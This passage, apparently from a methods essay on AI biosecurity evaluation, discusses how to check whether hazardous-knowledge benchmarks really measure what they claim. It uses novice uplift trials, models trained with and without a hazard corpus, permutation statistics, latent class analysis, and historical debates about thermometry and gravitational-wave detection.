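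### Trials away from the bench

Other studies have measured how much models help with written and computer-based work, and have found much larger gains. Zhang and colleagues let novices use models of about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. Across eight sets of tasks, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, and the odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 4.16. These two studies are not enough to tell whether help with written problems carries over poorly to laboratory work or the laboratory trial was too small to show how well it does.

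AISI found that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's news report *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes this as almost five times more likely, which confuses odds with probability. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the AI group succeeded, or 2.7 times the probability. AISI scored the protocols by a rubric and checked only selected ones in a laboratory. Transformer also quotes AISI as saying that its internal studies show novices succeeding at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Without a comparison group's success rate, readers can't tell from that statement how much the model contributed.

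The method has spread to cybersecurity. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which AISI commissioned, reports a randomized trial in which 157 people attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The trial focused on attackers below expert level, who have more to gain from help than specialists do.

### Sorting models by how much they help

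An evaluator could group models by how much they help novices in the laboratory, without using any written benchmark. She would randomly assign novices to use model A, model B or the internet alone, give them all the same laboratory task, and compare success rates. Models that clearly help would go in the high group, and models that clearly don't would go in the low group. She could then check whether a benchmark such as WMDP or VCT gives the high group higher scores. The benchmark could fail this check, because a laboratory result, such as whether a flask of cells is alive, doesn't depend on how a model answers multiple-choice questions.

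The 2025 trial can't serve this purpose, even apart from its size. Its participants could switch freely among models from three companies, and new models arrived during the study, so the result applies to the whole set of models and can't be attributed to any one of them. Hong and colleagues had also chosen the models partly for their high scores on VCT and two other biology benchmarks. That was sensible for a study of what the best models can do, but it left no low-scoring models for comparison.

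*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot in another field by the AI evaluation organization METR, shows how to fix the first problem. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same computer program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This result ranks the two models by how much they helped people, without using benchmark scores.

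The label would hold only for users like those in the trial. In the laboratory study, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The same model may therefore belong in the low group for philosophy graduates and the high group for biology students.

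Trials are also slow, though perhaps less expensive relative to benchmarks than they seem. One of the laboratory trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a benchmark of biology research tasks. He proposes running such trials about every six months and using the results to validate the benchmarks that developers run on each new model in between.

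### Why "no significant difference" is not a low group

The easiest mistake would be to put a model in the low group because a trial found no significant benefit. Suppose an evaluator tests many models in trials as weak as the 2025 one. Half of the models double a novice's odds of success and half do nothing. A trial detects a doubling 36% of the time, and finds a benefit that isn't there 5% of the time. Of the models with no significant result, the share that really do help is then

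0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) = 0.40.

Two fifths of the "low" group would belong in the "high" group, and 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.36), or 12%, of the models in the "high" group would be useless. A benchmark that perfectly distinguished helpful models from useless ones would get an AUC of only 1 − (0.40 + 0.12)/2 = 0.74 against these labels, so the evaluator might well discard it for a worse test.

Placing a model in the low group requires a trial precise enough to rule out any benefit large enough to matter, with that threshold set beforehand. The 2025 trial's 95% confidence interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate. The upper end corresponds to about 17% of novices completing the core tasks instead of 6.6%, an increase few people would call harmless. If the true rate were 7% with or without a model, a trial would need about 280 people in each group to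 have a 90% chance of ruling out a rise to 14%, nearly four times as many as the 2025 trial had. Until a trial of that size is run, the models in the 2025 trial belong in neither group.

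## Designing a check that uses several imperfect criteria

Every criterion discussed so far has a weakness. Training records miss documents that got past a filter, recovery tests can add knowledge as well as reveal it, and few laboratory trials are large enough to classify a model. An evaluator can still combine several imperfect criteria, as long as they don't all fail for the same reason. A hypothetical study of twelve models shows how she might do this and how much she could learn.

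### Twelve models and a new benchmark

Suppose six virologists have written a biology benchmark of 400 four-choice questions, drawing on 300 papers. An evaluator who had no part in writing it trains twelve models of the same size and design on the same amount of text. They differ in their random starting weights and in one part of their training data:

- Four models train on everything, including a corpus of documents on hazardous topics.
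- Four train without that corpus, with ordinary text in its place.
- Four negative controls train on the hazardous corpus but without an equally large corpus on geology.

The controls show how a model's scores change when it loses a large body of technical text unrelated to the hazard. To check that the two cuts are equally disruptive, the evaluator compares how much each one worsens the models' predictions of technical text from other fields.

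Twelve training runs at the scale of O'Brien and colleagues' models would cost about half a million dollars, if each run took 16,000 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip at $2.50 an hour. She could have used unlearning instead, which is much cheaper, but then she would have to show that the knowledge was gone. An unlearned model might also perform badly only on text about viruses, and a geology control would not detect that.

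Before anyone runs the benchmark, she randomly pairs starting weights with training data, gives a colleague a dated list of the groups, and passes the models on under code names. She also writes down which results she will exclude, such as those from a test run that crashes.

Blinding is useful even when a computer marks the answers, because people still choose the wording of the prompt, decide what to do with a reply that contains no answer letter, and rerun the test when a result looks suspicious. If they know which models are expected to score low, they may look harder for faults when one of those models scores high. Specialists who grade written answers have even more room for judgment.

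### What each criterion shares with the benchmark

The evaluator assigns each model to a group using only its training record. She uses three other criteria to look for labels that may be wrong: a relearning test scored on WMDP, written troubleshooting of failed experiments, and a laboratory trial with novices. For each criterion, she lists what it shares with the new benchmark.

| Criterion | Source papers | Authors | Format | Tuning on the benchmark's scores |
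|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training record | 12 of the 300 papers are in the corpus | none shared | different | none |
| Relearning, scored on WMDP | some shared | none shared | same | none |
| Written troubleshooting | none shared | one of the six | different | none |
| Trial with novices | none shared | none shared | different | none |

Most of the overlaps have a possible fix. She can report the results with and without the questions based on the 12 shared papers, ask someone else to write the troubleshooting tasks, and have the models write out their answers after relearning so that the format differs too. The tuning column remains free of overlap only if the virologists adjusted the difficulty of their questions using models outside the study.

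The corpus and the benchmark have to cover the same subject. If the corpus covered bacteria and the questions covered viruses, both groups would score the same and the evaluator would learn nothing about the benchmark. She can have other specialists choose the corpus to avoid copying the virologists' choice of papers.

A criterion can be independent of the benchmark and still be inaccurate. The trial with novices shares nothing with the benchmark, but the evaluator has the resources to test only two of the twelve models, and the results may be too imprecise to classify either. The relearning test covers all twelve but could share the benchmark's errors.

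### Agreement between benchmarks nobody has validated

An easier plan would be to run a second biology benchmark and see whether it ranks the models in the same order. Psychologists call such agreement convergent validity, and they normally compare a new test with one they have already validated. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that few, if any, AI benchmarks have been validated this way. A new benchmark may therefore agree with an old one when both are wrong.

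One study ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. One analysis tested whether rankings were more alike when two benchmarks shared a subject, such as reasoning or refusal, or an answer format. Both made rankings more alike, but the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for subject. When formats were classified only by whether the benchmark uses a language model as a judge, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and sharing a subject no longer had a positive effect.

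The multiple-choice version of one refusal benchmark produced rankings more like those of other multiple-choice tests than those of refusal tests with written answers. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed better with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Some BBQ questions have "not answerable" as the correct option, so a model can fail them by reasoning poorly without being biased.

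Differences in general ability also make benchmarks agree. Desai and colleagues, who did not adjust for general ability, found that knowledge and reasoning benchmarks often correlated as strongly with each other as with benchmarks on their own subject. If an evaluator ran two biology benchmarks on weak and strong models, the strong models would probably do better on both, even if neither benchmark measured hazardous knowledge. This matters less in the twelve-model study because all the models have the same size and design.

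Disagreement between benchmarks is also ambiguous. Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same declared subject often correlated weakly, but they don't take this as proof of poor construction, since a word such as "bias" can cover several different things. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) found the same problem within a single benchmark, HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. They analyzed results from 81 models. The best statistical model with a single underlying tendency to refuse predicted held-out results with an error of 0.322. Allowing separate tendencies for direct requests, requests inside longer scenarios and requests for copyrighted text reduced the error to 0.258.

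A hazard benchmark could mix knowledge of viruses, knowledge of toxins and skill at planning experiments. Its total score might then agree with a laboratory criterion because of only one of these, so the evaluator should report results for each as well as the total.

### Three explanations and their score patterns

The new benchmark might measure hazardous knowledge, general biology, or skill at answering technical questions. Any large cut in technical training data could damage that skill. Each possibility would produce a different pattern of average scores. These figures are invented, on the assumption that removing the hazardous corpus also removed a little ordinary biology.

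| What the benchmark measures | Trained with the corpus | Trained without it | Negative controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge | 65% | 35% | 65% |
| General biology | 65% | 58% | 65% |
| Skill at technical questions | 65% | 50% | 50% |

If the models within each group differ by only a couple of points, the AUC for "with" against "without" will be at or near 1 in every row, so the usual known-groups result doesn't show which explanation is right. The controls reveal damage to the ability to answer questions, because in the bottom row they score no better than the models never trained on the hazardous corpus.

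The controls don't distinguish hazardous knowledge from general biology, since removing geology from the training data affects neither. To separate the two, the evaluator needs an ordinary biology test in the same format. If the new benchmark measures only general biology, the models trained without the corpus should score about 7 points lower on both tests. If it measures hazardous knowledge, their scores should fall much more on the benchmark than on the biology test.

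Real results would probably be mixed. Suppose the groups average 65%, 41% and 60% on the benchmark, in the order of the table, and 65%, 57% and 60% on the ordinary biology test. The controls lost 5 points on both tests, which suggests some general damage. Compared with the controls, the models without the corpus score 19 points lower on the benchmark but only 3 points lower in ordinary biology. Neither general damage nor weaker ordinary biology explains the remaining 16 points.

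That subtraction assumes that the effects are additive and that the benchmark depends on ordinary biology as much as the biology test does. If scores within a group have a standard deviation of 2 points and the two tests vary independently, the standard error of the 16-point result is about 2, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the evaluator would have to estimate that standard deviation from very few models.

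### One chance in seventy

Suppose all four models trained with the corpus outscore all four trained without it. If the corpus had no effect on scores, how often would this happen? There are

8! / (4! × 4!) = 70

ways to choose which four of the eight models get the corpus, and because the evaluator drew lots, each was equally likely. Only one of them puts the four highest scorers in the expected group. The one-sided probability of perfect separation is therefore 1/70, or about 0.014. "One-sided" means that she predicted beforehand which group would score higher. If she had been willing to accept a perfect result in either direction, the probability would be 2/70.

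With so few models, a single comparison can determine whether the result is statistically significant. If a model without the corpus beats a model with it in just one of the 16 comparisons, the AUC is 15/16, and the probability of a result at least that good by chance is 2/70, or 0.029. If two comparisons are in the wrong order, the probability is 4/70, or 0.057, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

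The controls add information because they were also trained on the hazardous corpus. If the benchmark works and general damage is small, the four models that weren't trained on the corpus should have the four lowest scores of the twelve. The probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 495.

The calculation has to match the way the evaluator drew lots. If she had made four pairs, with matching starting weights within each pair, and tossed a coin for each, there would have been only 2⁴ = 16 possible assignments. Perfect separation would then have a probability of 1/16, or 0.0625, which misses the 0.05 threshold, although pairing may still reduce random variation.

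Saving each model at five stages of training would give her 20 sets of scores with the corpus and 20 without, but the probability of perfect separation by chance would remain 1/70. All five checkpoints of a model come from the same training run and have the same label, and she drew lots for only eight runs. Treating the checkpoints as 40 separate models would wrongly give a probability of about one in 138 billion. With one model per group and four checkpoints of each, the same mistake would give 1/70 when the true probability is 1/2.

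The same applies to different versions of one base model. Desai and colleagues' 53 models came from 31 families. They calculated uncertainty by resampling whole families, so that a developer's closely related models would not count as separate evidence. Stewart and colleagues likewise caution that common ancestry among models limits what they can conclude from their statistics.

The 1/70 probability makes luck an unlikely explanation for the result. It isn't the probability that the benchmark is invalid, because a test of general biology could also separate the groups perfectly. The earlier example with Bayes' rule showed this for other invalid tests.

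### Estimating errors without a perfect criterion

Latent class analysis can estimate how often each of several criteria is wrong, even when none of them is fully reliable. It treats a model's having or lacking the knowledge as a hidden ("latent") class, then looks for the error rates that best explain how often the criteria agree and disagree.

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two tests can be enough if an investigator gives both to two populations with different shares of sick people. Each test must have the same error rates in both populations, and the two tests' errors must be independent of each other among sick people and among healthy people.

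An example with models would need far more than twelve. Suppose an evaluator collects two pools of 200 independent models from different developers. She gives each model a relearning test and a written troubleshooting test, and records whether each test indicates hazardous knowledge.

| Result | Pool 1 | Pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 109 | 39 |
| Only relearning positive | 31 | 21 |
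| Only troubleshooting positive | 21 | 31 |
| Both negative | 39 | 109 |

She wants six numbers: the share of models in each pool that have the knowledge, and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. Each pool provides three independent counts, since the fourth follows from the total of 200. The two pools therefore give her six equations for six unknowns.

The solution is that 75% of pool 1 and 25% of pool 2 have the knowledge. The relearning test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and the troubleshooting test 80%. For example, these values predict the number of models in pool 1 that are positive on both tests:

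200 × (0.75 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 109.

A second solution, with "has the knowledge" and "lacks it" swapped, fits the data equally well. The evaluator rules it out by assuming that the tests do better than guessing.

If she had treated the relearning test as perfect, she would have attributed every disagreement to errors in the troubleshooting test. With the pools combined, she would have estimated the troubleshooting test's sensitivity and specificity at 74% each instead of 80%. Walter and Irwig describe the same problem in medicine, where researchers may assume that a senior clinician always makes the right diagnosis, at least compared with junior students.

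Hui and Walter's example compared two tuberculosis tests, the Mantoux and the Tine, in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. They estimated that the Mantoux missed 3.4% of infected people and the Tine missed 3.1%. These estimates were close to the results for 362 patients in the sanatorium study with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, where the Mantoux missed 3.0% and the Tine missed 3.3%.

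They considered independent errors reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. But the Mantoux and the Tine are both skin tests on the arm. The culture results suggest that this similarity did little to distort the estimates of missed infections, but they don't show whether it distorted the estimates of false positives. Someone who reacts to a related bacterium could test positive on both.

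### Criteria that make the same mistakes

Shared errors can make bad criteria look accurate. In a simple case, 100 models have hazardous knowledge, and two multiple-choice tests with four options per question each detect 80 of them, with no false positives. If the tests err independently, the second test will detect about 80% of the models that the first detects, so this overlap is a good estimate of the second test's sensitivity.

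| Overlap in errors | Both detect | Only one detects | Both miss | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only by chance | 64 | 32 | 4 | 64/80 = 80% |
| Halfway to complete | 72 | 16 | 12 | 72/80 = 90% |
| Complete | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80/80 = 100% |

In the bottom row, both tests miss the same 20 models, perhaps because those models answer in sentences instead of letters. Because the tests always agree, the analysis finds no errors and classes the 20 as lacking the knowledge. If a laboratory criterion that doesn't share this error correctly detects some of them, the analysis counts those detections as false positives, so the laboratory criterion looks the least accurate even though it is the best.

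Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues found this effect in simulated patients (*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, 2023). They modeled four similar blood tests that tended to err together in infected people, and a culture test that erred independently. An analysis that assumed all the tests erred independently underestimated the culture's specificity, and its 95% intervals for that specificity contained the true value in only 8.3% of simulations. Even so, Keddie and colleagues conclude that wrongly assuming independence is much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect.

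The data may not reveal which tests share errors. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, examined about half a million simulated data sets, each with four tests of which two shared errors. A common diagnostic plot identified the right pair 12.1% of the time and wrongly identified the other two tests 64.9% of the time. Assuming that the tests' errors were independent typically overstated the sensitivity of the related tests by 9 percentage points, and sometimes by 40.

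The size of the bias depends on how strong the shared influence is. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) reports that the bias is generally small even for influences of moderate strength. Okkaoglu and colleagues gave their related tests strong correlations, 0.5 or 0.9, among infected people. Two biology tests with four-choice questions based on the same papers could well be related that strongly, though nobody has measured it.

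An evaluator therefore has to infer the shared errors from what she knows about how the criteria were made, as in the dependence table. She should also compare the criteria with each other, since a second four-choice benchmark and relearning scored on WMDP may share errors even if neither has anything in common with the new benchmark.

She also can't learn from latent class analysis what the hidden class is. Suppose both tests measured whether a model copes well with technical prose, and the 75% and 25% were the shares of models in the two pools that do. The counts and estimated error rates would be the same, but the label "has hazardous knowledge" would be wrong.

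### In defense of mutual support

A defender of mutual support could point out that the thermometer and Binet's intelligence scale both became more trustworthy than the rough judgments they began with. Cronbach and Meehl called this the "bootstraps" effect, and they also questioned why one measure should count as the criterion.

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who judges how rigid patients are by whether they count the dots in a drawing, and who checks these judgments against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rates one easygoing patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening a blotter. If several tests and the psychiatrist broadly agree, we should conclude that they all measure something in common.

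Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) develops this defense from the history of thermometers. Scientists needed a reliable thermometer to learn how materials behave when heated, but they couldn't tell whether a thermometer was reliable without already knowing how materials behave. Chang argues that they made progress by accepting an imperfect system of knowledge and using it to build a better one, a process he calls epistemic iteration. He compares this with looking through his scratched glasses, which he can still see through well enough to find the scratches on them.

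One of Chang's cases concerns Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit, who tried to measure the temperature of a mixture of two fluids. The vessel's temperature affected the result. He could have avoided this by first bringing the vessel to the mixture's temperature, but that was what he was trying to find out. Chang suggests starting with the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two fluids, measuring the mixture, setting the vessel to the measured temperature, and repeating the experiment.

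Some invented figures show why this works. The fluids start at 20 and 60 degrees, and would settle at 30 if the vessel had no effect. The vessel absorbs a tenth as much heat per degree as the fluids do. Starting at 40, it gives a reading of

(10 × 30 + 1 × 40) / 11 = 30.9 degrees.

With the vessel at 30.9, the next reading is 30.08 and the one after is 30.01. Each round divides the error by 11, even though the experimenter doesn't know the right answer beforehand.

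In the 19th century, the French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers without an outside standard by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed in the same situation, even when he varied details of their construction. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, which was enough to reject them. Air thermometers did better, but Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* emphasizes that this was not a final proof, because someone could always think of another detail to vary.

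This defense works against an evaluator who refuses to use any criterion until it is perfect. A rough training record and a rough benchmark can each help find faults in the other. Regnault's rule also suggests a useful minimum requirement for hazard benchmarks. Two sets of questions on the same hazard, written by separate teams, should rank models in roughly the same order.

### The experimenter's regress

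The sociologist Harry Collins drew a more troubling lesson from the search for gravitational waves. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that a large aluminum bar was detecting about seven bursts of these waves a day. Six other experiments found none. Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* recounts from Collins's book that Weber criticized all six experiments, and that his critics found fault with five of them.

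The other detectors' failure to find gravitational waves counted against Weber only if those detectors were good. A good detector would find the waves if they were there, but scientists disagreed about whether they were there. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (Collins, 2018), he explains that experiments depend on skills nobody can fully write down, so scientists usually judge by the result whether someone did the experiment properly.

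A known-groups check can lead to the same dispute. If a benchmark fails to separate the groups, its critics will blame the benchmark, and its makers may blame the group labels. Cronbach and Meehl similarly point out that when two tests fail to correlate as expected, the fault could lie in either test or in the idea of what they measure.

Physicists tried to settle their dispute by calibrating the detector bars with electrical pulses as a substitute for gravitational waves. The critics' detectors appeared at least as sensitive as Weber's. But one researcher objected that a pulse enters at one end of a bar, while a wave acts on the whole bar. Collins concluded that calibration ended the argument only because scientists agreed to treat the pulses as equivalent to the waves.

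The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin disagreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, he considers the gravitational-wave case atypical because the substitute signal is clearly adequate in most experiments. Collins also relied on interviews in which scientists admitted judging one another's work by reputation, personality and even nationality. Feiten points out that these admissions don't prove the scientists had no scientific grounds available.

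Hazard benchmarks seem closer to Weber's case than to the ordinary experiments Franklin has in mind. The models trained without a corpus are also a substitute for every model that can't help with a weapon. They may not be a good substitute, because a model can infer facts that weren't in its training data. An evaluator can reduce this doubt by adding criteria of very different kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* describes the philosopher Ian Hacking's argument that if two quite different instruments show the same pattern, an error common to both is unlikely. A training record and a dish of living cells are different enough for this argument to apply, unlike two multiple-choice tests.

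### When a correction is more than a relabeling

Suppose K, one of the four models trained without the corpus, scores 63% on the new benchmark. If the evaluator moved K to the high group based on that score alone, she would learn nothing new about K.

She could instead use the surprising score to make a prediction. If the benchmark is right, K's training data should contain hazardous documents that the filter missed. She could ask auditors who haven't seen any scores to search the training data of all four models. Suppose they find 900 such documents in K's data and fewer than 50 in each of the others. She then has a reason that doesn't depend on the benchmark to relabel K. The finding also supports the benchmark, but only modestly, because a random guess would pick the one contaminated model one time in four.

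If the auditors find nothing unusual, K stays in the low group and the AUC stays below 1. A defender of the benchmark might then object that the auditors were careless, which starts the regress. To prepare for this objection, a colleague could secretly add 50 hazardous documents to the copies of the data that the auditors search, and everyone could agree beforehand that a competent audit must find at least 45 of them.

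Gravitational-wave researchers similarly tested their analysis by secretly inserting false signals into their detectors' data. Collins studied two of these exercises and found that the data alone didn't settle what the signals meant, because the analysis rested on assumptions that nobody could prove by calculation. The planted documents have the same limit, since real documents that slip past a filter may be harder to recognize. But the objector would now have to explain why auditors who found 45 planted documents would have overlooked hundreds of real ones.

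Chang's repeated measurements differ from circular reasoning in the same way. Each time the experimenter resets the vessel, he mixes the fluids again and can get a reading he did not expect. If he simply recorded the vessel's temperature as the mixture's, he could repeat the procedure forever without correcting anything. Moving K because of its score is equivalent to copying the vessel's temperature.

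Correction also takes time. Thermometers remained in use for generations while scientists improved them, but hazard benchmarks may not stay useful for long. Three of the four refusal data sets that Stewart and colleagues considered were already too easy for current models, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%, which left too little variation to analyze. If the new biology benchmark becomes that easy within a year, the evaluator may never get to test her corrected groups on twelve new models.
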